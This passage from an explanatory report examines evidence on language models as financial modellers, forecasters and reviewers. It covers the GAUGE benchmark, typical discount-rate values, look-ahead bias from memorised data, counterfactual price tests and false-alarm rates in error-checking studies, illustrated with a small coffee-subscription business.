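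A revenue forecast passed if it was within 5% of the key, an implied share price if it was within 10%, and a WACC if it was within half a percentage point. The median score was 0.33, so a typical analyst matched a third of another analyst's figures.

The pass rates depended heavily on the figure. Most analysts use the same formula for the cost of equity, which is the shareholders' part of the WACC:

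cost of equity = risk-free rate + beta × equity risk premium

The risk-free rate is the yield on government bonds. Beta measures how strongly a share moves with the market, and the equity risk premium is the extra return investors expect from shares over safe bonds.

| Figure | Comparisons within tolerance |
|---|---|
| Risk-free rate | 66% |
| Next year's revenue | 47% |
| Equity risk premium | 42% |
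| Tax rate | 32% |
| Beta | 27% |
| Long-term growth rate | 27% |
| Implied share price | 24% |
| WACC | 13% |

Analysts can look up a bond yield, but they have to estimate most of the other inputs to a discount rate. The median difference between two analysts was 147 basis points in the discount rate (WACC) and 25% in implied share price. In the simplest valuation formula, a business is worth C / (r − g), where C is next year's payment to its owners, g is the rate at which that payment grows forever, and r is the discount rate. If C is $1 million and g is 2.5%, the business is worth $15.4 million at a discount rate of 9%. Raising the rate by 147 basis points lowers the value by 18%, to $12.5 million.

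Some of the workbooks differed in date or purpose, and some were probably worse than others. Restricting the comparison to workbooks that used the same year's accounts left the median score at 0.33. None of the 14 share-price comparisons in that group agreed within 10%, although 14 is a small number.

Décaire, Sosyura and Wittry (2024), in *Resolving Estimation Ambiguity*, found almost the same disagreement in a much larger sample of more than 40,000 analysts' valuation models. Two analysts who published on the same company at the same time differed in WACC by an average of 140 basis points, mostly because they estimated beta and the risk premium differently. To estimate beta, 40% used the past five years of share prices and 32% used two years, and over 80% of analysts used the same period in all their reports. Analysts with high betas did not systematically choose low risk premiums, which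 they might have done if they were working backwards from a valuation they wanted.

Figures that differ this much can still be informed estimates. In *Valuation Fundamentals*, Décaire and Graham (2024) examined 78,509 analyst reports and found that the discount rates were unbiased predictors of future returns.

### Grading an assumption against a range

Lu and colleagues built a test called GAUGE, which uses software to check identities exactly, for example by confirming that the balance sheet balances in every forecast year. For assumptions such as the WACC, it checks whether the agent's figure lies in the range that professionals use.

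The researchers set the WACC range by taking the middle 80% of the rates that analysts used for companies in the same industry, then keeping only values within 374 basis points of the rate in one professional's workbook for that company. In the earlier comparison, 90% of differences between analysts were 374 basis points or less. If the industry range is 7.5% to 11% and the professional used 12%, the agent gets full marks for any rate from 8.26% to 11% and partial credit for rates slightly outside that range.

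To check whether the industry ranges were reasonable, Lu and colleagues recalculated them without each company's own workbooks. The ranges still included about 82% of the professional WACCs for those companies. But the ranges are fairly loose, since they excluded only 58% of the altered values when the researchers moved each WACC up or down by 294 basis points.

This method avoids penalizing reasonable disagreement, but it can't show whether an agent worked out its WACC, because an agent that wrote the industry's typical rate for every company would usually get full marks. Other criteria, such as whether the revenue forecast builds on prices and volumes, come closer to testing the reasoning. Of the 56 criteria, software grades 29, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 grades 23, and numerical rules like the WACC range cover the other four.

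### Agents, analysts and students

The researchers ran 24 agents on 48 companies. Each agent received three years of accounts, the share price, and any published management forecasts. It had to build a five-year three-statement model with a DCF valuation, write a short investment memo, and list its main assumptions with a source for each. Fifty-five people each did three tasks with the same inputs.

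| | Overall score | Mechanical criteria passed | Judgement criteria passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 senior analysts | 88.3 | 92.5% | 88.9% |
| 18 junior analysts | 66.0 | 85.8% | 59.1% |
| 25 finance students | 43.2 | 65.7% | 45.2% |
| Claude Fable 5, the best agent | 53.4 | 93% | 78% |

All 24 agents did better on mechanical construction than on judgement, with a median gap of 26 percentage points. The gap was 26.7 points for junior analysts but 3.6 for senior analysts, so the judgement criteria are not simply harder for everyone. The typical agent's profile looks like that of someone who has learned to build a financial model but has little experience of choosing what goes into it.

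The judgement category also includes copying the company's past accounts correctly and using the right definition of free cash flow, neither of which requires much judgement. The 26 points are therefore only a rough measure of how much worse agents are at choosing assumptions.

The overall scores are harder to interpret. Fable 5 passed more criteria of both kinds than the junior analysts did, and fewer of its workbooks had serious structural faults, yet its overall score was 12.6 points lower. A criterion earns 60 points for a pass and 100 for excellent work, which could explain some of the gap. But the 29 exact checks can't earn more than 60 each, and under the published rules a workbook with the top mark on every criterion would normally score about 79. The senior analysts' average is higher than that, and the paper doesn't explain how. The pass rates are a safer comparison. The best agent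 passed clearly fewer of the judgement criteria than senior analysts did, but more than juniors.

The agents also had only 30 minutes per attempt, while the people had no limit and typically took three to five hours. The time limit alone probably doesn't explain the gap, because the median completed run took about nine minutes. But the agents were instructed to work efficiently, and the researchers switched off extended thinking for most of them. With more time to think and different instructions, some would probably have done better.

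Using a language model as judge is a smaller concern than it first appears. The judge, Claude Opus 4.8, is one of the two top agents, both of which come from the same company. When OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol regraded 96 of the workbooks, it graded every agent more strictly but still ranked Fable 5 first. In a separate check of 460 verdicts, Opus 4.8 matched the consensus of human experts 86.7% of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 89.4% of the time.

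### Round discount rates

Lu and colleagues found signs that agents often supply typical values. Of 532 completed runs that reported a WACC, 40% gave a multiple of 50 basis points, such as 8.5% or 9%, compared with 12% of 120 professional workbooks. Whole percentages made up 27% of the agents' figures and 7% of the professionals'.

If every WACC had one decimal place and all final digits were equally common, 20% of the figures would be multiples of 50 basis points. The agents' share was 40%, which suggests that many of them chose a familiar rate or round inputs that led to one.

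Rounding a WACC to the nearest 50 basis points does little harm in itself, since it changes the figure by at most 25 and two professionals typically differ by 147. It matters as evidence of where the figure came from, but that evidence is imperfect. For Emerson Electric, an industrial company, Fable 5 reported a WACC of 8.85%, which looks specific to the company. It calculated this from 85.4% equity at a cost of 9.75% and 14.6% debt at 3.6% after tax. But a bond yield of 4.25%, a beta of 1.1 and a risk premium of 5% would also give a 9.75% cost of equity, and all three are ordinary enough for an agent to supply from memory.

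Fable 5's list of assumptions gave cell B19 on the workbook's own WACC sheet as the source of the 8.85%. GAUGE's software checks that a cited cell exists and isn't empty. The citation helps a reader follow the calculation, but a figure elsewhere in the plan doesn't justify the 8.85%.

The agents had little choice but to supply some of these values themselves, because the inputs included neither a beta nor a bond yield, and they had no internet access and were instructed not to ask questions. The professionals had market data when they built their workbooks. The gap between 40% and 12% therefore reflects access to data as well as judgement. The 55 people faced the same restrictions as the agents, so their rounding would be a fairer comparison, but the paper doesn't report it.

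### Typical values in professional work

Professionals rely on standard values too. In *An Evolving World Order* (2025), a survey by the valuation firm Kroll, almost half the participants said they used the equity risk premium that Kroll recommends. Kroll's audience may use its figures more than other analysts do. The recommended values are also round. For example, in January 2026, Kroll (2026) set its premium for the Eurozone at 5.0% to 5.5%.

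Standard inputs can make companies look more alike than investors believe they are. The CFA Institute (2026) compared WACCs with market-implied discount rates, which are the rates that make the present value of a company's forecast cash flows equal its current market price. Within a sector, the middle 80% of market-implied rates spanned about six percentage points on average, compared with three for WACCs. Some of the extra spread may come from errors in the cash flow forecasts, which change the implied rate.

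A typical value can be costly when it is wrong for the case. *The WACC Fallacy* found evidence that many firms with several divisions apply one discount rate to every division. Such firms invest too much in divisions that are riskier than their main business, because the single rate makes projects there look more valuable than they are. In one of the paper's examples, a discount rate two percentage points too low overstates a project's value by 25%.

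### Whether models simply prefer round numbers

Research on number choice suggests that the round WACCs don't come from a general preference for round numbers in language models. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026) examined which numbers models pick from a range. Models with instruction tuning, the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, avoided round numbers. With a range up to 20, they chose multiples of 10 at 12% of the rate that random picking would give, and with a range up to 100, they never chose them. Models without this training did not avoid round numbers.

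So models don't write round numbers in every setting. It seems more likely that they write 9% for a discount rate because such figures are common in text about discount rates, just as 7 and 42 are common answers when someone asks for an arbitrary number. This is an inference from two different tasks, and nobody has tested it directly on valuations.

Mellers and colleagues found that typical human forecasters also favoured round probabilities, those divisible by 10%, while the best ones were more likely to use steps of 1% (cited in *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters*, 2025). But a round figure can also be an honest way to show that an estimate is rough. For example, an owner who writes "about 10%" for her renewal losses may understand them better than a model that writes 11.3%.

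### Standard formulas and missing details

Agents knew the general method much better than they adapted it to a company. In GAUGE, they defined free cash flow correctly in 98% of the cases where it applied. The definition is the same for most companies:

free cash flow = operating profit after tax + depreciation − capital spending − increase in working capital

Depreciation spreads the cost of equipment over its life, and working capital is mainly the money tied up in stock and unpaid bills.

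Only 2% of the workbooks separated maintenance spending from growth spending where the distinction mattered. The coffee company will have to replace worn-out packing machines every few years, but it only needs to add machines while orders are growing. A DCF that treats both kinds of spending as permanent will undervalue the company.

Missing data doesn't explain why 98% failed. The inputs gave only total capital spending, so an agent couldn't have split it exactly, but the lowest passing mark required only that the agent acknowledge the distinction in words.

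Agents also rarely tested the assumptions that mattered most to the business. Only 9% passed the criterion for a sensitivity analysis on an operational assumption, such as prices or sales volumes. This kind of analysis shows how the valuation changes when an assumption does. Fable 5's workbook for Emerson varied only the WACC and the long-term growth rate, which appear in almost every DCF, so its table didn't show what would happen if Emerson sold less equipment.

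The clearest example of supplied values came from Step 3.7 Flash, StepFun's own model. Its balance sheet for the tobacco company Altria showed $15 billion of goodwill and other intangible assets, $5 billion of other long-term assets and $500 million of other current assets. It entered these same amounts for every year, past and future, although none appeared in the inputs. It also coloured them blue, which analysts use to mark figures entered deliberately.

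The workbook lost marks because too few of its forecast cells contained formulas. That check measures how an agent built the workbook, so three correct constants would have lost the same marks.

### Agents rank companies about as well as analysts do

Lu and colleagues also found evidence that the agents' discount rates contained real information. They ranked the companies by the agents' discount rates (WACC) and compared this with the ranking from professional workbooks. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orderings and about 0 for unrelated ones, was between 0.36 and 0.42, compared with 0.38 between two professionals who covered the same companies.

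Agents gave riskier companies a higher WACC about as reliably as one analyst's rates predict another's, although the agents' figures were coarser. There would have been no such agreement if the agents had written the same WACC for every company or chosen rates at random.

This doesn't show that the agents worked from the facts of each company. Suppose an agent gave every electricity utility a WACC of 7% and every software company 10%. Its ranking would partly match a professional's, because utilities are usually less risky, but the agent would have considered only each company's industry. Comparing rankings within industries would help show whether agents used other facts about each company, but the paper doesn't report such a comparison. Lu and colleagues conclude that agents are weak at deriving company-specific figures rather than at ranking risk in general. That fits their results but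 goes a little further than the WACC data can show.

If they are right, a model's suggestions are more useful for comparisons than for exact values. A model may correctly give monthly subscribers a higher cancellation rate than annual ones, even though the rate it gives for either group is just a typical value.

Statisticians face a similar problem when they ask language models to suggest plausible values before looking at data. *Using Large Language Models to Suggest Informative Prior Distributions in Bayesian Statistics* (2025) reports that models were overconfident in the values they suggested. *LLM knowledge for improved Out-of-Distribution Tabular Prediction* (2026) deals with this by taking the expected effects and their relative certainty from a model, then using data to set their overall weight. The owner could likewise rely less on a suggested renewal rate as her own records accumulate.

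### Industry tables and fine-tuning

Lu and colleagues tried two ways to improve the agents' judgement. They first gave the agents tables of the assumptions professionals had used in each industry, leaving out figures from the company in the task. This raised the valuation part of the score by 4.0 points out of 100, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.3 to 6.7, and did not change the mechanical part. Giving the agents worked examples instead raised the valuation score by 1.0 point, which could easily be chance.

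The gains were mostly on criteria that the researchers graded against professional values. This is unsurprising, because the tables and the grading ranges came from the same collection of workbooks. If a table shows that most WACCs in an industry lie between 7.5% and 11%, an agent can choose 9% and get full marks. The agent now supplies a better typical value, which is useful, but it still hasn't worked out a rate for the company.

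The second attempt was fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on examples of the task. The researchers used 146 examples and tested the result on 15 companies:

| Part of the score | Change after fine-tuning | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Valuation | +8.4 | +1.8 to +14.9 |
| Assumptions | −4.9 | −8.9 to −0.6 |
| Overall | −0.8 | −3.6 to +2.0 |

The model gave more plausible valuations but did worse on the assumptions behind them, and its overall score barely changed. Lu and colleagues conclude that agents learned the usual range of professional figures from their data, but not the judgement behind those figures.

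That describes the result fairly, but the experiment is a weak test of whether training can improve judgement. The examples came from Claude Opus 4.8, which had passed only 68% of the judgement criteria as an agent. The researchers then selected examples by their scores on the exact checks, which favoured careful construction. Training a model on senior analysts' reasons for their assumptions could produce a different result.

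## Do the figures respond correctly when the facts change?

If a model worked out a figure from a fact about the business, the figure should change when the fact does, whereas a figure that is just a typical value will probably stay the same. The owner of the coffee company can test her plan by requesting a second one with a single fact changed, then checking whether the figures that depend on that fact change by the right amounts and the others stay the same. This is a counterfactual test, because the second plan describes the business as it would have been under different facts. It is similar to changing a step in the model's written working, but the owner can do it herself because the change is to her request.

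### Cutting the price to $270

Suppose she lowers the price from $300 to $270 and tells the model to keep every other assumption the same. Year 2 has 4,000 customers, so revenue falls by 4,000 × $30 = $120,000. A year of coffee still costs the company $120 per customer, and marketing and other costs don't depend on the price, so gross profit and profit should also each fall by $120,000.

A model might instead keep gross profit at 60% of revenue, which was its share in every year of the original plan. The two methods give different columns:

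| Year 2 | Price $300 | Price $270, supply cost kept at $120 | Price $270, margin kept at 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $1,200,000 | $1,080,000 | $1,080,000 |
| Supply cost | $480,000 | $480,000 | $432,000 |
| Gross profit | $720,000 | $600,000 | $648,000 |
| Marketing | $80,000 | $80,000 | $80,000 |
| Other costs | $420,000 | $420,000 | $420,000 |
| Profit | $220,000 | $100,000 | $148,000 |

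The last column adds up, but its supply cost is wrong. The cost falls to $108 per customer, even though the roaster charges the same whatever the company's customers pay. This mistake makes the three-year profit $568,000 instead of $400,000.

At a price of $300, subtracting $120 per customer and taking 60% of revenue give the same gross profit, so no check of the original table could show which method the model used. The two methods give different answers only when the price changes.

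The same test can expose a plug. In year 3, the price cut should reduce profit from $540,000 to $300,000. If the new plan still shows $540,000, and other costs have dropped from $740,000 to $500,000 without explanation, the model has almost certainly kept the profit fixed and adjusted the costs to fit.

### Holding everything else fixed

A lower price might attract more customers, so raising the customer count is reasonable, but a model that does so isn't following the instruction. With 4,400 customers in year 2 at $270 each, the company would make a profit of $144,000. That is close to the wrong answer of $148,000, so the owner needs to compare every line, not just the profit.

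She should also try a change that ought to have no effect, such as a new company name or a more cheerful description of the same sales. If the forecast moves, it depends on something it shouldn't.

Where she makes the change also matters. If she asks for a revision in the same conversation, the model may copy some of the old figures, which are still in the text. If she starts a new conversation, the model may choose different assumptions by chance. For example, if it set other costs at $450,000 instead of $420,000, profit would be $30,000 lower even if she had changed nothing. She can avoid this by stating every assumption in both requests, or by running each version several times and comparing the averages.

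When the plan is a spreadsheet, she can change the price cell directly, as a reviewer does in a sensitivity analysis. This tests only the formulas the model has already written, but those can fail too. They did in the one fully correct workbook for the daily ten-year task.

### Altered word problems and altered earnings reports

Researchers first ran tests like these on school arithmetic, partly because models might have seen the published problems and answers during training. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2024) turned such problems into templates and filled them with new names and numbers. Most of the models they tested became less accurate when only the numbers changed. Accuracy fell much further when the problems included an added sentence that seemed relevant but didn't affect the answer.

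The models tested were from 2024 or earlier, mostly from before developers began training models to write out their reasoning at length, so the size of the falls is weak evidence about a reasoning model of late 2026. The test design is still useful because a financial plan also mixes facts that should affect a figure with facts that shouldn't.

Khaybullina (2026), in *Momentum, Commentary Tone, and Earnings Surprise in LLM Financial Forecasts*, applied a similar design to company earnings. Each artificial announcement gave a company's earnings per share, the earnings analysts had expected, the share price trend over the previous 20 days, and some commentary. Khaybullina reversed these inputs independently and measured how far each reversal moved a model's score for one answer over the other. To turn good news into bad, Khaybullina raised the analysts' expectation and left the earnings unchanged,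 so a model had to compare the two numbers to detect the reversal.

Six small models each received 2,016 prompts. Reversing the earnings news changed one model's score by 86.80 percentage points and another's by only −0.19. In five of the six models, reversing the tone of the commentary had a larger effect than reversing the earnings news, even though the tone carried no information. The price trend also had a larger effect than the earnings news in five models, but this is easier to defend because a trend might help with forecasting.

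Some of the models may have ignored the earnings news because they couldn't interpret it. Their accuracy ranged from 51.0% to 95.8% on a separate test of whether they recognised what the numbers showed. All six models had fewer than eight billion parameters and answered without writing out their reasoning, so a larger model might do much better. The experiment still shows that a plausible forecast can depend more on a report's wording than on its figures.

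### GPT-4 and anonymous company accounts

The best-known evidence that a language model can draw real conclusions from financial figures comes from *Financial Statement Analysis with Large Language Models* (Kim, Muhn and Nikolaev, draft of November 2024), a University of Chicago study. The researchers gave GPT-4 Turbo a company's balance sheet and income statement and asked whether the company's earnings would rise or fall the following year. They removed the company's name, replaced the years with labels such as t and t − 1, and put every company's accounts in the same format. They gave the model no commentary from managers and no description of the industry.

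The comparison with professional analysts covered 39,533 annual forecasts for 3,152 companies between 1983 and 2021. Kim and colleagues used the analysts' median forecast.

| Forecaster | Direction of earnings correct |
|---|---|
| Assuming last year's change continues | 49% |
| GPT-4, simple prompt | 52% |
| Analysts, within a month of the results | 53% |
| Analysts, four to six months after the results | 57% |
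| GPT-4, prompt with steps to follow | 60% |

The longer prompt told the model to note trends, calculate ratios and draw them together before answering, as an analyst would. The eight-point gain over the simple prompt suggests the written steps contributed to the answer, as they did for algebra problems.

On the full sample of 150,678 company-years, GPT-4 scored 60.3%, and a neural network trained specifically to predict earnings scored 60.5%. These scores are modest for a question with two possible answers, but annual earnings are very hard to predict. The analysts' forecasts contained useful information that GPT-4's lacked, so GPT-4's forecasts were not better in every respect.

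GPT-4 predicted only the direction of the change. A model may correctly predict that the coffee company's profit will fall after a price cut but still get the amount wrong, for example by putting the profit at $148,000.

### Memory that looks like forecasting

Most of the earnings that GPT-4 predicted had been public for years when OpenAI trained it. A model trained on the outcomes can give the right answer without analysing anything. Researchers call this look-ahead bias.

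Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025), in *The Memorization Problem*, argue that a model's answers about the past can't show whether it is using recall or analysis. Suppose a researcher asks a model what happened after a certain date. The researcher wants to know how the model would answer if its training text had stopped at that date, but can only observe the answer it gives after training on later text. If that answer is right, the model might or might not have reached it without the later text. A wrong answer doesn't settle the matter either, because the model may be repeating what people believed at the time.

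They then measured how much GPT-4o remembers. They asked it for economic and market figures from before and after October 2023, when its training data ended:

| | Before October 2023 | After |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployment rate, average error | 0.03 points | 0.26 points |
| S&P 500 daily close, average error | 0.61% | 16.87% |
| S&P 500 daily close, given the previous two closes, average error | 0.50% | 0.64% |
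| Same, direction of the day's change correct | 80.8% | 54.4% |

The third row shows how easily memory can go unnoticed. The error hardly grows after the cutoff, because the index rarely moves far in a day and repeating the previous close is usually a good guess. The direction of the change is harder to guess, and the model's accuracy on it drops from 80.8% before the cutoff to little better than chance afterward.

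Telling a model to ignore part of its training data does not seem to work. When Lopez-Lira and colleagues instructed GPT-4o to ignore everything after 2010, its answers on whether economic growth exceeded 2.5% were correct for 97.6% of the quarters before that date and 98.0% of those after it. For quarters after its real training cutoff, 40% of its answers were correct, although that figure comes from at most six quarters.

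These tests show that GPT-4o remembers a great deal about prominent statistics. The theoretical argument shows only that recall could explain any correct answer about the past. We need further evidence about a particular forecast to judge how likely that explanation is.

### Anonymous accounts, altered accounts and later dates

Hiding a company's identity should make it harder for a model to rely on memorised facts about that company, but it doesn't always work. Lopez-Lira and colleagues masked the names, numbers, places and dates in an earnings call by the furniture company Ethan Allen, and GPT-4o still identified the company, the quarter and the year. It also identified every anonymised call by Apple, Meta and Microsoft.

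Unlike bare accounts, those calls contained text, such as references to design centres and a delayed order. GPT-4 could not make informed guesses when Kim and colleagues asked it to identify the company and year from anonymous accounts. It also did no better than usual on the financial crisis and the COVID years, although remembering that most companies did badly then should have helped. Lopez-Lira and colleagues would reply that a failed guess is weak evidence against memorisation, since another prompt might elicit the memory and a model can recognise an industry or a period without naming the company.

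The neural network's score is a better reason to think that GPT-4 did not need memory. The network learned only from earlier years' accounts and reached about 60%, so the accounts contain enough information for that score. Widespread recall would probably have produced a much higher score, as it did for economic growth. A few of GPT-4's points could still come from memory.

Masking can remove facts that a forecaster needs, so a fall in accuracy may come from this lost information rather than from the model no longer recalling the outcome. *Anonymization and Information Loss* (2025) separates the two effects by using earnings calls from after the models' training data ended, whose outcomes the models could not have memorized. However, Lopez-Lira and colleagues cite a study in which models forecast better from anonymous headlines than from the originals, apparently because the models' knowledge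 of the company interfered with their forecasts.

Another approach is to alter a company's accounts slightly. Small changes should stop a model from recognising the company by its exact figures without changing the company's prospects, so a forecast based on analysis should remain about as accurate. Lopez-Lira and colleagues cite a study in which GPT-4o's accuracy fell to chance after such changes. The researchers who ran it suspected memorisation. *Caution Ahead* (2025) similarly attributes much of the apparent success of AI models in accounting and finance to look-ahead bias and other artefacts, and finds their numerical reasoning extremely poor.

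If accuracy falls to chance, how much that shows depends on how large the alterations were. Suppose a researcher changes a 10% rise in sales to a 10% fall. A model that uses the accounts correctly should now predict lower earnings. That forecast will be wrong about the real company, whose sales rose, so the model would lose accuracy for responding correctly to the altered facts. A fairer score would count how often the forecast moves in the direction the new figures imply, as in the price test.

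Forecasts about events after the training data ends give the cleanest evidence, provided there are enough of them. Suppose a model scores 60% on past events, partly from memory, but its real skill is 55%. On 200 later events, the margin of error is about seven points either way, so the model could easily score 60% again and appear not to have relied on memory. On 5,000 events, the margin is about 1.4 points. Kim and colleagues found similarly strong results for 2023 earnings, which lay outside GPT-4's training data. This counts in their favour, but the sample was smaller and covered only one year, when many companies faced the same economic conditions.

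Later work has found that memory affects forecasts less than models' near-perfect recall of economic statistics might suggest. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) tested whether forecasts were more informative where a model showed more signs of remembering the period. For companies' capital spending, a one-standard-deviation increase in the memory score strengthened the link between forecast and outcome by about 12%, which was barely statistically significant. The effect disappeared after the training cutoff. An effect of that size would inflate a model's forecasting record but not account for all of it.

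The evidence on newer trading agents is less favourable. *The Only Edge Was Memorized in Training* (2026) tested agents built on five models with 598 earnings announcements and 409 sharp share-price falls after bad news. None of the agents beat simple rules such as buying before every announcement. When a GPT-based model received only a company's stock symbol and the dates, it predicted the direction correctly for 59.2% of announcements before its training cutoff and 53.3% after. It had no financial information to analyse, so memory is the natural explanation for the higher figure. But with 598 announcements in all, the six-point gap could also be due to chance.

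Outcomes that nobody could have predicted from the information given can reveal, without any later data, that a model is relying on memory. *Lookahead Bias in Pretrained Language Models* uses this idea and finds signs of look-ahead bias when models predict election winners from candidates' biographies. In a similar test that Lopez-Lira and colleagues describe, Llama models included COVID-19 when listing the risks companies faced before the pandemic.

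Imperfect memory can also make forecasts worse. *Approximate Recall, Approximate Forecasts* (2026) found that models' forecasts disagreed with market prices mainly where the models confidently misremembered nearby facts, and less where the models remembered nothing.

The coffee company is new, so no model can have memorised its results, and every figure in its plan is for a period after the training cutoff. A model's record on famous companies from past years may therefore overstate how well it will do here. It can still recall a renewal rate or an advertising cost from some other business, though it may do so wrongly.

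### What a pass leaves open

If the plan's year 2 profit falls to $100,000 when the price falls to $270, and the figures that shouldn't change stay the same, the profit depends on the price correctly, at least for a change of that size. This is better evidence than the original table, because a plan copied from another business or built on a fixed margin would have failed this test.

A plan can pass this test even if its other assumptions are wrong. In the version of year 2 where 30% of customers leave and each new one costs $120 to acquire, the same price cut turns a loss of $12,000 into a loss of $132,000. Profit again falls by $120,000, so both versions pass, although one shows a profit and the other a loss.

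A correct response to one fact also doesn't guarantee a correct response to another. A plan can be correct for the price but still show $80,000 for marketing, instead of $104,000, after the owner says that 30% of customers will leave. She has to test each fact that matters to her, and preferably some of them together, since losing customers costs more when replacements are expensive.

Passing the price test also doesn't show how the model produced its answer. An ordinary spreadsheet formula passes every time, and so would a model that had memorised a standard template for subscription businesses. Khaybullina raises the same caution about the earnings experiment, which measured what the forecasts depended on, not the models' internal reasoning.

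The price test can miss a plug. If the model chose year 3's other costs to reach a profit of $540,000 and then kept them as an ordinary assumption, the price cut would still correctly lower profit to $300,000.

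## How well do models and people catch errors by reviewing a plan?

Asking a reviewer to check a finished plan for mistakes is simpler than rewriting the plan under changed facts, so most people will try it first. The reviewer may be an accountant, a second model, or the model that wrote the plan.

Two rates describe how good a reviewer is. Recall is the share of faulty plans the reviewer flags, and the false alarm rate is the share of sound plans the reviewer flags. Both are needed because a reviewer who flags every plan has perfect recall but doesn't help the plan's owner.

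### Company accounts with one altered figure

*FINVERBENCH* (Panda, 2026) measured both rates for language models. Panda took the balance sheets, income statements and cash flow statements that 43 large American companies had filed with the securities regulator, and confirmed that the main accounting identities held. Software then made copies with one wrong figure each, usually off by 0.5% to 20%. In some copies, net income differed between the income statement and the cash flow statement.

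The main test had 43 clean sets of statements and 62 altered ones. Panda told each model to work through a list of common accounting checks, ignore small rounding differences, and decide whether the statements contained an error. Panda compared the 14 complete model runs with an ordinary program that tests 15 accounting relations.

| Reviewer | Altered sets flagged | Clean sets flagged |
|---|---|---|
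| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 50% | 21% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% | 51% |
| Qwen 3 235B | 94% | 74% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 87% | 84% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 98% | 95% |
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 95% |
| GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek V3.2, MiniMax M2.5 | 100% | 100% |
| Rule-based program | 52% | 0% |

Nine of the fourteen runs flagged at least 95% of the error-free statements. Seven of those flagged all 105 cases, so they would have scored just as well without reading the figures. Their accuracy was 59% because 59% of the cases contained an error.

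Newer models were not reliably better. Claude Sonnet 4 (2025) raised no false alarms, while two later Claude models flagged every clean set.

### Correct sums and wrong conclusions

Panda examined GPT-4.1's 41 false alarms and found that 39 pointed to a real but harmless discrepancy. For example, the model added up cash, unpaid customer bills and inventory for the network equipment company Cisco, and got $18.2 billion. It reported an error because the balance sheet listed total current assets of $35.0 billion. The other $16.8 billion was in current assets that Panda's simplified statements left out, such as prepaid expenses. The model had added correctly, so a calculator would not have prevented this false alarm.

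A reviewer could make the same mistake with the coffee plan. Suppose the wages, rent, software and insurance mentioned in the plan add up to only $665,000 of the $740,000 in other costs. The plan contains an error if these items are meant to be the full list, but not necessarily if they are only the largest ones, and the reviewer can't tell which is true from the sums alone.

Panda's prompt partly caused the false alarms. The models were instructed to check whether cash, money owed by customers and inventory add up to total current assets. They don't for any company with other current assets, so a model that followed the instruction literally would flag Cisco. GPT-4.1 passed only UPS and Berkshire Hathaway, whose visible line items happened to add up to roughly the totals.

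Panda acknowledges the problem and wrote a second prompt warning that statements may omit components, but reports no results for it. MiniMax M2.5 also flagged every clean set under two other prompts, but that is only one model. The results therefore show how these models behaved with one flawed checklist, and a better prompt might have lowered the rates considerably. A business owner writing her own checklist could easily make the same mistake.

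Claude Sonnet 4's perfect score also depended partly on a flaw in the test. The software that altered the figures didn't round them, so $532 million could become $534.66 million in a statement that otherwise used whole millions. Some of the model's explanations cited the odd decimals as a sign of error. When Panda rounded the altered figures, the model's recall fell to 79%. It missed 13 of the 62 errors but still raised no false alarms.

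### What the rule-based program could and couldn't find

The rule-based program raised no false alarms either. On the full collection of 1,942 altered sets, it caught every error that broke a link between two statements, but only 31% of arithmetic errors within a statement and 14% of errors in comparisons with the previous year. At its strictest setting, the size of an error hardly mattered. The program caught an error if the altered figure belonged to a relation it tested, and missed it otherwise.

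When Panda extended the program to 30 relations, some with components missing from the statements, the program caught every error but also flagged every clean set. For example, Cisco's visible current assets don't add up to the total even before anyone changes a number, so if someone raises its inventory by 2%, the mismatch isn't evidence of a change.

It is therefore unclear how Claude Sonnet 4 caught as many rounded errors as it did. It may have detected unusual changes from the previous year, or checked valid relations that the program didn't include. It may also have used the true figures from its training data, because the companies' filings are public, and Panda can't rule this out.

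The study has other limitations. Panda worked alone, with help from Claude on the code, analysis and writing, and reports no affiliation with any AI developer. The errors were random changes to single figures, but a real mistake or fraud often changes several figures together. None of the models is among the strongest of late 2026.

Reviewers may do better when they can compare two records. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Automating Financial Statement Audits with Large Language Models*, gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 a company's financial statement and a list of transactions. Neither model flagged any correct statement, and both flagged every statement in a sample where each contained one error. However, GPT-4 had also generated the transactions and inserted the errors, which may have made the task easier.

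Noticing an error was much easier than finding and fixing it. GPT-4 identified the faulty entry 74% of the time but completed the whole audit, which included citing the right accounting standard and correcting the statement, only 4% of the time. Both models are now old, and the test for a complete audit was strict.

### How much a warning is worth

Suppose a lender receives 100 plans and 10 contain an error. A reviewer catches all 10 but also flags 95% of the 90 sound plans, or about 86. Only 10 of the roughly 96 warnings are correct, so a flagged plan has about a 10% chance of being wrong, nearly the same as any plan had before the review.

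In general, the share of warnings that are right is

pr / (pr + (1 − p)f)

where p is the share of plans that are faulty, r is the recall and f is the false alarm rate. The result depends on p as well as on the reviewer. If half of the plans were faulty, 51% of the same reviewer's warnings would be right, although the reviewer would be no better at telling good plans from bad ones.

When most plans are sound, even a small false alarm rate can make many warnings wrong. Panda's test had 43 clean sets, and a reviewer who flags none of them could still have an underlying false alarm rate of about 8%. Suppose a reviewer has Claude Sonnet 4's recall of 79% on rounded figures, and 10% of plans are faulty. If the false alarm rate is zero, every warning is right. If it is 8%, only 52% are. The test was too small to distinguish between these two cases.

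A verdict of "no errors found" can be useful even if the reviewer misses some errors. If 10 of 100 plans are faulty, a reviewer with 79% recall and no false alarms passes the 90 sound plans and about two faulty ones, so a plan that passes has roughly a 2% chance of being faulty, down from 10%. For the rule-based program, with 52% recall, the chance is about 5%. These figures apply only to the kinds of error each reviewer was tested on. If the coffee plan wrongly assumes that nobody leaves, it could pass both reviews because its totals would still agree.

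### Asking a model to check its own answer

Many people ask the model that wrote a plan to check it. Huang and colleagues found in 2023 that language models often failed to correct their own reasoning when given no new information. This isn't surprising, because the second attempt uses the same network and request, plus a first answer that may be wrong.

Models trained to reason at length now often recheck their steps before they answer, so a user may get some of the benefit of a review without asking for one. But longer reasoning did not prevent false alarms in Panda's test. DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, flagged 95% of the clean statements, and GPT-5.5 at a medium reasoning setting flagged all of them.

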